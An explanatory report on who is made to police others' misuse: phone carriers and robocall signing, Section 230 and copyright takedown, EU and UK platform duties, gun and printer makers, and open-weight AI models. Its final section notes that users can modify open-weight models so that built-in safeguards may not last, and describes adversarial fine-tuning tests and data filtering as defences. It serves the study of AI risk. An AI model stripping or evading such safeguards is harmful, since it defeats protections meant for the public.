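The FCC may need to remove only a small number of carriers. ZipDX, a conferencing company that studies robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed, and 45 for 90%. But carriers earn money from the calls they carry, so they have little reason to refuse any. The National Consumer Law Center described how other carriers kept accepting scam calls from a provider called SK Teleco, even though investigators tracing the calls had repeatedly told them where the calls came from. Expelled operators can also return under new company names, and much of the FCC's July 2026 proposal on the database is about keeping them out.

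### What has changed since 2021

More calls now carry a signature, but progress has been uneven. TransNexus, which sells software for signing calls, measures the share of calls that still have a signature when they arrive. That share fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025. Five years after the deadline, it had recovered to 54.8%, the highest yet, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026).

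Calls with lower grades are more likely to be robocalls. In August 2026 TransNexus classed 1.6% of A-graded calls as robocalls, compared with 3.8% of B-graded calls and 7.8% of C-graded ones. But A is by far the most common grade. Of every 10,000 calls, about 3,380 arrived with an A and 800 with a C, so about 54 robocalls had an A and 62 had a C. TransNexus put robocalls at 3.2% of all calls, or about 320 in every 10,000, so a carrier that blocked every C-graded call would miss most of them. It would also block about 740 calls that weren't robocalls.

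Many of the A grades are wrong. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. Large carriers seem more careful than small ones. The analytics company Transaction Network Services (TNS) told the FCC that in the first half of 2025, certain top carriers gave an A to around 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while the other carriers gave an A to 57% of theirs.

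It is much less clear that people receive fewer scam calls. The share of unwanted robocalls coming from the seven largest carriers fell from 8% to 2% between the first halves of 2022 and 2023, and TNS's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN Gap* (2023) attributes the drop to call signing. But robocallers may just have moved to smaller carriers. Americans still received more than a dozen robocalls a month on average, according to the FCC (2025). In November 2026, Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* put illegal robocalls at billions a month.

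The FCC estimates that calling scams take about $850 million a year from their victims, and that wasted time and nuisance raise the total cost into the billions. None of these figures compares losses before and after the duty to sign calls began, so there is much stronger evidence that carriers sign more calls than that signing protects people. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026) reports that some kinds of spoofing have declined, but scam calls persist, especially from overseas or through chains of resold numbers.

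### Old networks, small carriers and foreign calls

A call loses its signature if it crosses one older, non-IP network. TransNexus partly blames such routes for the fall in signed calls up to September 2025. Some carriers may choose these routes simply because they are cheapest, but a group of businesses led by ACA International, a debt collectors' association, told the FCC that scammers deliberately use old connections to remove the signature. The FCC has proposed banning carriers from deliberately choosing a non-IP route when they could use an IP one.

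Small carriers are the most likely to have old equipment. TNS (2026) found that in 2025 carriers signed 85% of the traffic between the largest companies but only 17.5% of the traffic between smaller ones. The share for the largest companies was almost the same in 2024, at 86% (TNS, 2025). Scammers can therefore easily avoid the best-guarded carriers, much as money launderers can avoid banks.

Calls from abroad are even harder to vouch for. The American company that brings a foreign call into the country, known as a gateway provider, rarely knows the caller, so it normally gives a C. The C still identifies the company that let the call in, but a fraud ring can avoid it by setting up its own American telephone company. According to the bankers' association, most illegal calls start inside the United States for this reason. Once the victim answers, a second call over the internet connects them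 to a scammer overseas.

The FCC voted on 19 November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers, according to *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026). The aim was to prevent espionage as well as scam calls.

### The identification proposals of 2026

FCC rules already require a carrier to know its customers and take "affirmative, effective measures" against illegal calls, but leave the method to the carrier. In April 2026 the FCC asked for comments on requirements much closer to a bank's customer checks, which it cites as a model. Under the FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), a carrier would collect a name, physical address, government identification number and second telephone number from every new or renewing customer. High-volume callers would also have to state how they plan to use the service. The carrier would verify the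 details and keep them for four years after the customer left.

In May the FCC proposed that carriers do stricter checks on the companies that send them calls. A carrier would have to identify anyone who owns at least 10% of such a company, compared with 25% in the banking rules. It would also have to monitor the company's traffic and cut the company off if it was a likely source of illegal calls. The proposal would extend the current rule, which covers only a "high volume" of illegal traffic, to every illegal call.

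The FCC argued that checking companies is more practical than checking the public, since the database listed 10,872 providers in April 2026 while the country had 471 million retail telephone connections. Checking companies is also less intrusive, because most of the people behind those connections will never make an illegal call. Some people buy prepaid phones without showing identification, and the FCC asked how far the new checks should apply to them.

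The April document also proposes a base penalty of $2,500 for each illegal call when a carrier breaks the customer rule. At that rate, the fake Biden calls alone would have cost Lingo about $9.9 million. A carrier earns very little from a single call, so the penalty would give it a strong reason to investigate suspicious customers. It might also lead the carrier to refuse them without investigating, as some banks do with migrants who send money home. The FCC asked whether carriers that complete the required checks should have a safe harbour from enforcement. A safe harbour would weaken both incentives.

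## Online platforms: immunity, takedown and duties of care

An online platform stores what its users supply, shows it to strangers and often chooses who sees it, whereas a telephone company only carries calls. American law gives platforms broad immunity for most of this material and a conditional safe harbour for copyright. The European Union and the United Kingdom also require platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

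### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 after two court decisions about early online services. In 1991 a court dismissed a libel claim against CompuServe, reasoning that the company was more like a bookseller than a newspaper because it did not review what appeared on its forums. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it removed offensive posts, so it could be held liable for the ones it left up. A service could therefore lower its legal risk by not moderating at all.

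Section 230 removed that problem with two rules. Courts may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided, and a service is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. Under the first rule, a claim fails if the defendant is an online service, another person supplied the material, and the claim would treat the service as the material's publisher.

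Under Section 230, a claim that treats an online service as the publisher of a user's post fails even if the service knew about the post. In 1995 an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts mocking the victims of the Oklahoma City bombing and gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received a stream of threatening calls and repeatedly asked AOL to act, but new advertisements kept appearing. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that Section 230 barred his claim. It reasoned that if a complaint could create liability, a service would have to investigate every complaint or delete whatever anyone complained about.

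*Shielding the Messengers* (2012), a defence of the law by the civil liberties group CDT, notes that the immunity does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property. The immunity also does not cover material that the service helped to create.

### A copyright notice from complaint to counter-notice

For copyright, Congress chose a conditional safe harbour. Section 512 of the Copyright Act, added in 1998, protects a host from paying damages for its users' infringements if it removes material when the owner complains and has a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. The host does not have to search for infringements itself. *Cox v. Sony*, a dispute involving an internet provider, arose from the repeat-infringer condition.

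Suppose a guitar teacher posts a ten-minute lesson that includes twenty seconds of a well-known song.

1. The record label sends a notice to the agent whom the host has registered to receive complaints. The notice identifies the song and the video, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unlawful. The label must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that it is entitled to act for the copyright owner.

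2. The host removes the video "expeditiously", a word that the statute does not translate into hours, and tells the teacher. It does not have to decide whether the label is right.

3. The teacher may send a counter-notice declaring, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. It must include the teacher's name, address and telephone number, and agree to the jurisdiction of a federal court.

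4. The host forwards the counter-notice to the label. It must restore the video between 10 and 14 business days later, unless the label reports that it has sued.

5. If the label does sue, the video stays down and the court decides.

A teacher whose video is lawful may therefore lose it for two weeks or more, and must give a home address to a company that may sue. The label takes less risk, because the statute allows damages against a sender who knowingly misrepresents that material infringes, but not against one who makes an honest mistake.

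The host has little reason to resist either. It might earn a few dollars from the video, whereas a court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes. CDT explains that a host that ignores a notice does not automatically lose a lawsuit, because the ordinary rules of copyright then apply. But the host gives up near-certain protection and would have to rely on an expensive legal defence.

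Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield tested the accuracy of takedown notices in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). They drew a random sample of 1,826 requests from more than 108 million that companies had shared with a public archive over six months in 2013, and examined each by hand. About 4% were plainly wrong because the material they targeted did not match the work they named. If the sample was representative, about 4.5 million of the archived requests had this flaw. Nearly 30% of the sample was questionable when less clear-cut problems were included, such as a possible fair use or a notice that failed to identify the material properly.

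The researchers judged the requests largely on paper, and some of the questionable ones may have targeted real infringements, so the 30% figure is not the share of removals that were unlawful. Almost all the requests concerned Google's search results and came from automated senders, so the rate could differ at a small video host. In a separate sample of requests about Google's image search, 70% were questionable, but one person had sent more than half of them. Without that person's requests, the share was still more than a third.

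The researchers also interviewed hosts and copyright owners. Some hosts said they removed material even when they doubted the complaint, because they feared losing the safe harbour. Many rarely saw a counter-notice, the step meant to correct mistaken removals, so few mistakes were corrected that way. The study did not measure whether takedown reduced copying, so it is much better evidence about the procedure's errors than about its benefits.

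### Removing immunity: FOSTA

In April 2018 Congress narrowed Section 230's protection with a sex trafficking law known as FOSTA. The law made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases. It also let states prosecute websites for some trafficking-related crimes and let victims sue a website whose own conduct broke the federal trafficking law.

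Platforms reacted before anyone enforced the law. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements in March 2018, days after the Senate vote, although many of them had nothing to do with prostitution. The company said it could not take the risk without jeopardising its other services.

The Government Accountability Office reported in June 2021 that the Justice Department had brought only one case in almost three years under the new crime created by FOSTA. No victim had won damages under the provision on aggravated cases. Prosecutors told the auditors that they had succeeded with older laws on racketeering and money laundering. The FBI had already seized Backpage, the largest site for such advertisements, five days before the president signed FOSTA.

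A criminal law could still deter people even if nobody was prosecuted under it, and some sites did close. But the auditors found that the trade had spread across more sites, many run from abroad. Investigators found it harder to locate victims because Backpage had often answered police requests for information, while foreign sites might ignore them. The seizure of Backpage probably contributed more to this difficulty than FOSTA did.

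Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf's *Erased* (2020) surveyed 98 sex workers who worked online. About 72% said their finances had become less stable after FOSTA and the loss of Backpage, and about a third reported more violence from clients. Many had used the closed sites to advertise and to screen clients. The survey recruited through sex workers' own networks and relied on participants' memories, so the percentages may not hold for sex workers in general. Still, its results and the auditors' suggest that the law quickly harmed people it was partly meant to protect. There is very little evidence that it reduced trafficking.

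### Systemic duties in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) keeps Europe's safe harbour for hosts and adds duties about how a platform works, which apply regardless of what happens to any particular post. The heaviest duties fall on very large online platforms and search engines, which are those used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people. The European Commission enforces these duties. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that in August 2026 the Commission added Reddit and Roblox to its list as platforms and ChatGPT as a search engine. National authorities supervise smaller platforms, which have fewer duties.

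A very large platform must examine how its design, algorithms and users' behaviour could spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. It must take reasonable measures against those risks, pay for an independent audit, and give researchers access to data. It must also offer users at least one recommendation system that does not rely on profiling them. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and can add daily penalties if the platform still does not comply. Banning a service is much harder and requires a court.

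The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023 extends to much smaller services. It covers search engines, pornography sites and nearly any service on which users can encounter each other's content, whatever its size, if the service has a significant number of British users or targets the country. Each service must assess the risk that people will use it for listed crimes such as fraud, terrorism and child sexual abuse, and take proportionate steps to reduce that risk. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from lawful but harmful material, and pornography sites must check users' ages.

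Ofcom, the communications regulator, publishes codes of practice, and a company that follows them counts as having met the related duties. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Both laws require something like a bank's anti-money-laundering programme. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) finds the same sequence in British rules for platforms and for finance: identify risks, introduce safeguards, watch for failures and correct them. A platform can therefore comply while some illegal posts remain online, and it can break the law by assessing risks poorly even if nobody points to a particular post.

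### Fines in 2025 and 2026

On 5 December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against the social network X. According to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026), X's paid "blue checkmark" deceived users and exposed them to impersonation scams, and its advertising archive was too unreliable for researchers. These were breaches of transparency duties, so the Commission did not rule in this decision on whether X had done enough to reduce illegal content. The Commission had opened proceedings almost two years earlier, on 18 December 2023 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*).

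In May 2026, the European Commission imposed the first large fine over a risk assessment, charging Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, €200 million. *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu had based its assessment on general information about online shopping rather than evidence about its own site. When an independent testing organisation bought goods there as a mystery shopper, a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. Temu had also failed to examine properly whether its recommendations and paid influencers spread illegal goods.

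In October the Commission accepted a plan under which Temu will analyse its own risks and use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures work. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that an interim assessment is due within four months. Temu could assess its risks properly without reducing them, and in a separate preliminary finding in November the Commission alleged that Temu's measures against illegal products were also inadequate. A second round of mystery shopping would show whether the goods had become safer.

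AliExpress, another Chinese marketplace, was fined €550 million in July for failures in assessing and reducing risks. Corder (2026) calls it the largest fine yet under the DSA, and DW (2026) reports that the company plans to appeal. Other cases end without a fine, such as the European Commission's settlement with Meta, which committed to making it easier for Facebook and Instagram users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

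The Commission has also begun to challenge product design. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for a campaign group that favours strict enforcement, describes preliminary findings about infinite scrolling, autoplay and recommendations on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. None of these cases has yet provided evidence that users are better off.

Britain has fined more companies but collected very little. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee, counts 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. By early October only two providers had paid, for a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the amount fined. Most of Ofcom's early cases concerned small, risky services based abroad, some of which had structured their companies to avoid enforcement.

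Intermediary liability is based on the idea that the company is easier to reach than the wrongdoer, which is often false for these sites. Ofcom can ask a court to order other intermediaries, such as internet providers and payment companies, to block or stop serving a site, but only while the site is still breaking its duties. If the site adds age checks or blocks British visitors, Ofcom cannot use these orders merely because a fine is unpaid. Griffiths suggested that Parliament remove this limit.

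The duties can have an effect even when fines go unpaid. In September 2026 Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for lacking age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and Ofcom (2026) reported that the site had introduced the checks. Supervision can also work without a penalty. X has begun sending quarterly reports on how it handles users' complaints about suspected hate and terror content, according to Ofcom (2026). But age checks can also push people towards virtual private networks, which can make a British user appear to be in another country. When the age rules took effect in July 2025, Proton, a company that sells such networks, reported that British sign-ups had risen more than fourteenfold.

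### The argument over immunity

Defenders of Section 230 begin with the premise that a host has little interest in defending any one user's speech. Suppose a diner posts a harsh but true review, and the restaurant threatens to sue the review site. The site may earn ten cents from the review, while a lawsuit could cost it $50,000 even if it wins. Without immunity, the site would do best to delete the review. CDT argues that such risks would make services block too much and would keep new companies out of the market. Start-ups cannot afford the lawyers and moderators that large platforms can.

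The volume of content makes mistakes unavoidable. If a platform carries 100 million posts a day and judges 99.9% of them correctly, it still makes 100,000 mistakes daily. Strict liability for the harmful posts it missed would push it to remove more lawful ones.

Critics reply that immunity protects companies that know about a serious harm and could easily stop it. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send more than a thousand men to Herrick's home and workplace, some of them expecting to act out a rape fantasy. Herrick and others complained to Grindr about 100 times. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that Section 230 barred most of his claims against the company. In *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017), the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes proposed keeping the immunity only for services that take reasonable steps against unlawful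 uses they know about.

A platform may also profit from the harm. In Kraakman's terms, a company paid for each scam advertisement has inadequate incentives to refuse it. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Meta had projected, in internal documents, that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and overly inclusive. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not done enough about scam advertisements, which had been shown billions of times in the EU. Its proposed remedies include verifying who advertisers are and sharing warning signs with banks (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

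Defenders answer that it would take a trial to decide whether a platform took "reasonable steps", so a small forum could win and still be ruined by the legal costs. They add that a duty to act on complaints would invite false ones. The copyright study supports them on this point, and the reaction to FOSTA suggests that platforms may abandon a whole category of lawful speech to avoid a small legal risk. But repeal would not make platforms liable for everything their users do. A victim would still have to prove an ordinary legal claim, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) took a narrow view of what counts as aiding a wrong.

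The case for immunity is therefore much stronger for users' own speech than for paid advertising. A platform has far fewer advertisers than users, and it takes money from advertisers and can check who they are before publishing their ads. These checks would cost money and turn away some honest small businesses, but they would not require the platform to judge whether every restaurant review is true.

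### Repeal in Congress and narrowing in the courts

In December 2025 Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, giving Congress and the companies time to agree on a replacement. Bills that add specific duties have made more progress. The Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent.

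The House passed a package of child-safety bills in June 2026, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that a competing Senate measure was an obstacle. The chambers disagree over a duty of care for social media companies, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). A Senate committee advanced four proposals in August, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* notes that several senators had called the House package "toothless". A duty of care could make companies answerable for features such as addictive design, though these bills would not repeal Section 230.

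Courts have already moved in that direction. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving, because the claim concerned Snap's own product. In 2024 the Third Circuit held that TikTok engaged in its own speech when it recommended a "blackout challenge" to a ten-year-old, who died attempting it.

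On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued, so thousands of lawsuits against social media companies can continue. In *Section 230*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick and Beadon argue that the ruling removes the law's main benefit, which was to end weak cases before they became expensive. A company with a good defence may now have to pay for years of litigation before it wins, which Meta can afford more easily than a new competitor can.

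## Makers of general-purpose tools: video recorders, guns, printers and open-weight models

The maker of a video recorder, a gun or a printer usually loses control of the product after selling it, whereas an online platform can remove a post or close an account at any time. American courts rarely make toolmakers pay for what their customers do, so legislators who want toolmakers to prevent misuse normally have to write a specific duty into law. Central banks and some state legislators have sought controls built into the tools.

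### From the video recorder to file sharing

Film studios sued Sony because people were using its Betamax video recorder to copy television broadcasts. An appeals court held Sony liable, but the Supreme Court reversed in 1984. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the Court borrowed a rule from patent law about ordinary goods with many uses. Under this rule, the seller of a device is not liable for its buyers' infringement if the device is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Court found that recording a programme at home to watch later was one such use.

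The test depends on what a product can do rather than how most people use it. If nine in ten buyers had copied films to sell and the rest had recorded the evening news, Sony would probably still have had a defence.

In 2005 the Court limited this protection. Grokster distributed software that let people exchange any kind of file directly between their computers, but people mainly used it for copyrighted music and video. Grokster had marketed it to users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service, and earned more when people used it heavily. The Court held that a company that takes "active steps" to encourage infringement can be liable even if its product has lawful uses.

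Grokster had also chosen not to filter out copyrighted files. The Court counted this as evidence of intent, but said that failing to take precautions would not have been enough by itself. Two companies could therefore distribute identical software, and only the one that promoted it for piracy would be liable.

### Knowledge without active help

Outside copyright, the usual claim against a supplier is aiding and abetting, which means helping someone else commit a wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, victims of an ISIS attack sued several social media companies, alleging that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms but failed to remove its accounts. The Court rejected the claim in 2023 because the companies had treated ISIS like any other user and given it no special help.

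A 1943 case against Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy, is an example of special help. The facts come from *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), in which the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy quotes a later ruling. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, or about 300 times as much morphine. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. The Supreme Court held that Direct Sales could be convicted of assisting the doctor's crime.

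In the later case, *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*, Mexico sued seven American gun makers over weapons that reached its drug cartels. The Court ruled unanimously for the gun makers in June 2025, although it had "little doubt" that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the makers knew it. Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale or the dealers responsible. The makers sold to independent distributors, who supplied the dealers, and Mexico did not allege that rogue dealers got better terms than honest ones.

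Mexico also complained that the makers had not developed serial numbers that criminals could not remove. The Court answered that federal law did not require such serial numbers, and that failing to develop them did not amount to joining in the crime.

### The statutory shield for gun makers

Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting because American gun makers have a legal protection that Sony and Twitter lacked. In the late 1990s, cities began suing the industry over the costs of gun crime. Chicago sued 22 manufacturers, 12 shops and 4 distributors in 1998. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over other people's crimes.

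The main exception covers a company that causes the harm by knowingly breaking a law on selling or marketing guns. Carelessness alone is not enough. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) notes that an earlier version of the bill would have allowed suits for gross negligence, but Congress dropped that provision. Senator Dianne Feinstein objected that no other American industry had such immunity, though Section 230 gives online services something comparable.

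Courts have allowed some suits against gunmakers to proceed. Connecticut's highest court let families of victims of the Sandy Hook school shooting sue over the marketing of the rifle used there. They alleged that the advertising promoted using the rifle for illegal attacks and so broke the state's law on unfair trade practices. As in Grokster's case, the company risked liability because of how it had promoted its product.

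### Cox v. Sony

In March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court applied a strict test of intent to an internet provider in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. A firm hired by record companies to trace illegal file sharing had sent Cox 163,148 notices over about two years, identifying the connections involved. According to the ruling, the record companies pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion.

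All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable on this claim, and six joined Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended customers to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service "tailored" to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither. Law professor Tyler Ochoa concludes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the opinion seems to reject an older test, under which a company could be liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it.

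Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have ruled for Cox on the narrower ground that a notice identified a connection but not the person using it, who might be anyone in the household or even a neighbour. She thought the majority's rule went much too far, because it would let a provider serve, without liability, a customer who said a rival had cut him off after years of piracy. She also argued that the rule made the copyright safe harbour pointless for internet providers, because they would have no liability to be protected from.

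Under these rulings, a supplier that sells the same product to everyone on the same terms is not normally liable for misuse, even if it knows that some buyers will misuse the product and it could do more to stop them. It risks liability if it promotes the misuse, gives a particular wrongdoer special help or, in copyright cases, sells a product with no substantial lawful use. Knowledge of a specific misuse can still matter in aiding and abetting cases. Sotomayor gave the example of a person who hands someone a gun knowing for certain that he will shoot somebody with it.

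The rule suits honest manufacturers, who can predict what it requires and need not investigate their customers. But it gives them little reason to reduce misuse, and this lack of incentive is the second of Kraakman's conditions for compelling a company to act as a gatekeeper. A company can still be liable for its own dangerous design, as the parents argued in the case about Snap's speed filter, and legislators can still create new duties by statute.

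### Banknote detection

By the 1990s, colour copiers, scanners and image software could make passable copies of banknotes. More than thirty central banks and note-printing authorities belong to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which developed detection technology and supplies it to makers of equipment and software. The manufacturers adopted it voluntarily, so the central banks did not need to sue anyone.

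When someone tries to copy or print an image, the software checks it for features that the central banks put into their banknotes, and stops if it finds them. In 2002 the computer scientist Markus Kuhn noticed one such feature, a pattern of five small circles that colour copiers recognised. The central banks' group says that its system for computers cannot track how a person uses the computer.

Banknotes suit this kind of control unusually well. The central bank designs the note, so it can add a mark that machines easily recognise. The number of designs is limited, and they change slowly. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to print a realistic copy of a banknote, so a refusal rarely inconveniences an honest user. The manufacturer does not have to identify its customers or guess what they intend.

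The system's main fault was secrecy. Adobe added the detection to Photoshop in 2003 without telling customers, who found out when the program would not open their images of banknotes. Adobe said it had kept quiet at the central banks' request.

The effect of detection on counterfeiting is uncertain. The US Secret Service told Bloomberg in 2014 that nearly 60% of the counterfeit money recovered in the country in 2013 had come from inkjet or laser printers, up from less than 1% in 1995. Detection did not end digital counterfeiting, but good printers became much cheaper and more common over those years, and nobody knows how many more forgeries people would have made without detection.

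### 3D printers and gun parts

A 3D printer builds an object from a digital design, usually in thin layers of plastic. People use these printers to make toys, artificial limbs and spare parts, and some make guns. A gun made at home has no serial number for the police to trace, and its maker avoids the background check that a licensed dealer must carry out. Federal figures cited in Lieb (2026), *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, show that police recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, but not how many of them were printed.

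In May 2026 New York became the first state to require 3D printers to block the printing of guns. The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) prohibits selling or delivering a 3D printer in the state unless it has "blocking technology", which checks each design before printing and blocks any that would produce a gun or certain gun parts. The attorney general can go to court to stop unlawful sales, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. Gunsmiths with state and federal licences can get permission to buy a printer without the technology.

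The ban is unlikely to start before 2029. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) gives a group of experts a year to recommend standards. The state then has nine months to write rules, and the ban begins a year after that. If the experts decide that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state does not have to write rules until they decide that it is. The state may also build a library of gun designs for companies that develop the detection software.

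California passed a similar law, AB 2047, in September 2026, but it depends on a standard that does not yet exist (text in CalMatters' *AB 2047*, 2026). From July 2027, the state's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM International, a private standards body, has published a standard for blocking technology. If a published standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to issue requirements, and the sales ban starts a year later. If no standard exists by July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban may never take effect.

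Earlier, much stricter drafts would have created a public list of approved printers and made it a crime to disable the blocking technology in order to make guns. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to that crime because of its effect on open-source software, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*. The final law contains neither provision. It also exempts existing machines, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*.

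The Washington State Legislature considered a blocking duty in *HB 2321*, but the bill stalled in committee, as Stevenson reports in *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*. It would have required blocking technology that worked with "a high degree of reliability" and that even a user with "significant technical skill" could not bypass. Manufacturers would have had to vouch for the technology under penalty of perjury, according to a summary by the bill-tracking service BillTrack50.

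Washington instead enacted HB 2320 in March 2026. The Seattle Medium's *Governor Ferguson Signs Gun Bill* says the law prohibits people from unlawfully making guns with 3D printers or computer-controlled milling machines, and restricts the distribution of digital gun designs. The law therefore targets people who make guns or share the designs, not the companies that make the machines.

### Whether a printer can recognise a gun

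A gun part is much harder to recognise than a banknote. Barros Farrar points out in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that many parts look like pipes, hooks or other things people print every day. No central authority designs printable guns or marks them so that machines can detect them, and new designs can appear at any time.

Even a fairly accurate detector could block many lawful objects. Suppose people in a state send a million designs to their printers each month, and 100 are for gun parts. A detector that catches 90% of gun parts and wrongly rejects 1% of everything else would stop 90 gun parts and about 10,000 lawful prints. A manufacturer could block fewer lawful prints by making the detector less sensitive, but the detector would then miss more gun parts.

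Opponents also object to building checks into general-purpose tools. Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* quotes a critic who notes that nobody makes lathes "phone home before turning metal". The comparison fits because New York's definition of a 3D printer includes computer-controlled machines that cut material away. The software has to examine every design, though most have nothing to do with guns. Barros Farrar also reports a fear that governments or companies could later add other objects to the list, such as protest symbols or patented spare parts.

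Supporters reply that a control doesn't have to stop determined experts, because many other people would give up if an ordinary printer blocked the job. *LEADING THE WAY* (2026), a statement by the campaign group Everytown, describes how police found two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose. A printer with such a control might have stopped someone like that. But nobody has tested the idea on a large scale, and more than three million printers without a mandatory control are already in use worldwide.

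Both state laws allow for this doubt by imposing the duty only if it is feasible. The 1994 wiretap law similarly let the telephone regulator excuse carriers from changes that were not reasonably achievable. Such conditions are a sensible safeguard when legislators cannot tell whether a technology will work, but they mean neither state yet has a working control.

### Open-weight models after release

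An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer has a strong defence under the rules that protected Sony and Cox. The same model can translate letters, write software and summarise medical research, and knowing that some people will use it for fraud does not show that the developer wanted them to. The Congressional Research Service expects the Cox ruling to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' copyright infringement. A developer that advertised its model as a phishing tool would have a much weaker defence. Courts may also treat a developer differently when the claim is that it was itself careless, and current suits against AI companies raise this question.

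A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this for copies that run elsewhere. If it discovers a dangerous capability after release, it can take down its own download page, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Users can also modify the model, so the developer cannot be sure any built-in safeguard will last.

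Before release, the developer still has full control of the model and can test it for dangerous capabilities, filter the training data, delay the release or offer the model only through its own servers at first. The developer also needs to test altered versions, because some users will modify the model. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that even these versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and added little to what existing open models could do.

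Filtering training data can also make open-weight models harder to misuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of several fairly small models. The models stayed poor at the subject even after considerable further training on it, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. But the researchers found filtering insufficient by itself and recommended combining it with other defences.

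Filtering should work best where the dangerous knowledge is specialised, such as how to make a particular pathogen more harmful. It is much less suitable for fraud, because writing a phishing message takes the same skills as writing an ordinary business email, and a developer could not remove one ability without damaging the other. Cybersecurity lies somewhere between the two, because finding a flaw in a program is useful both to criminals and to the people who fix it.

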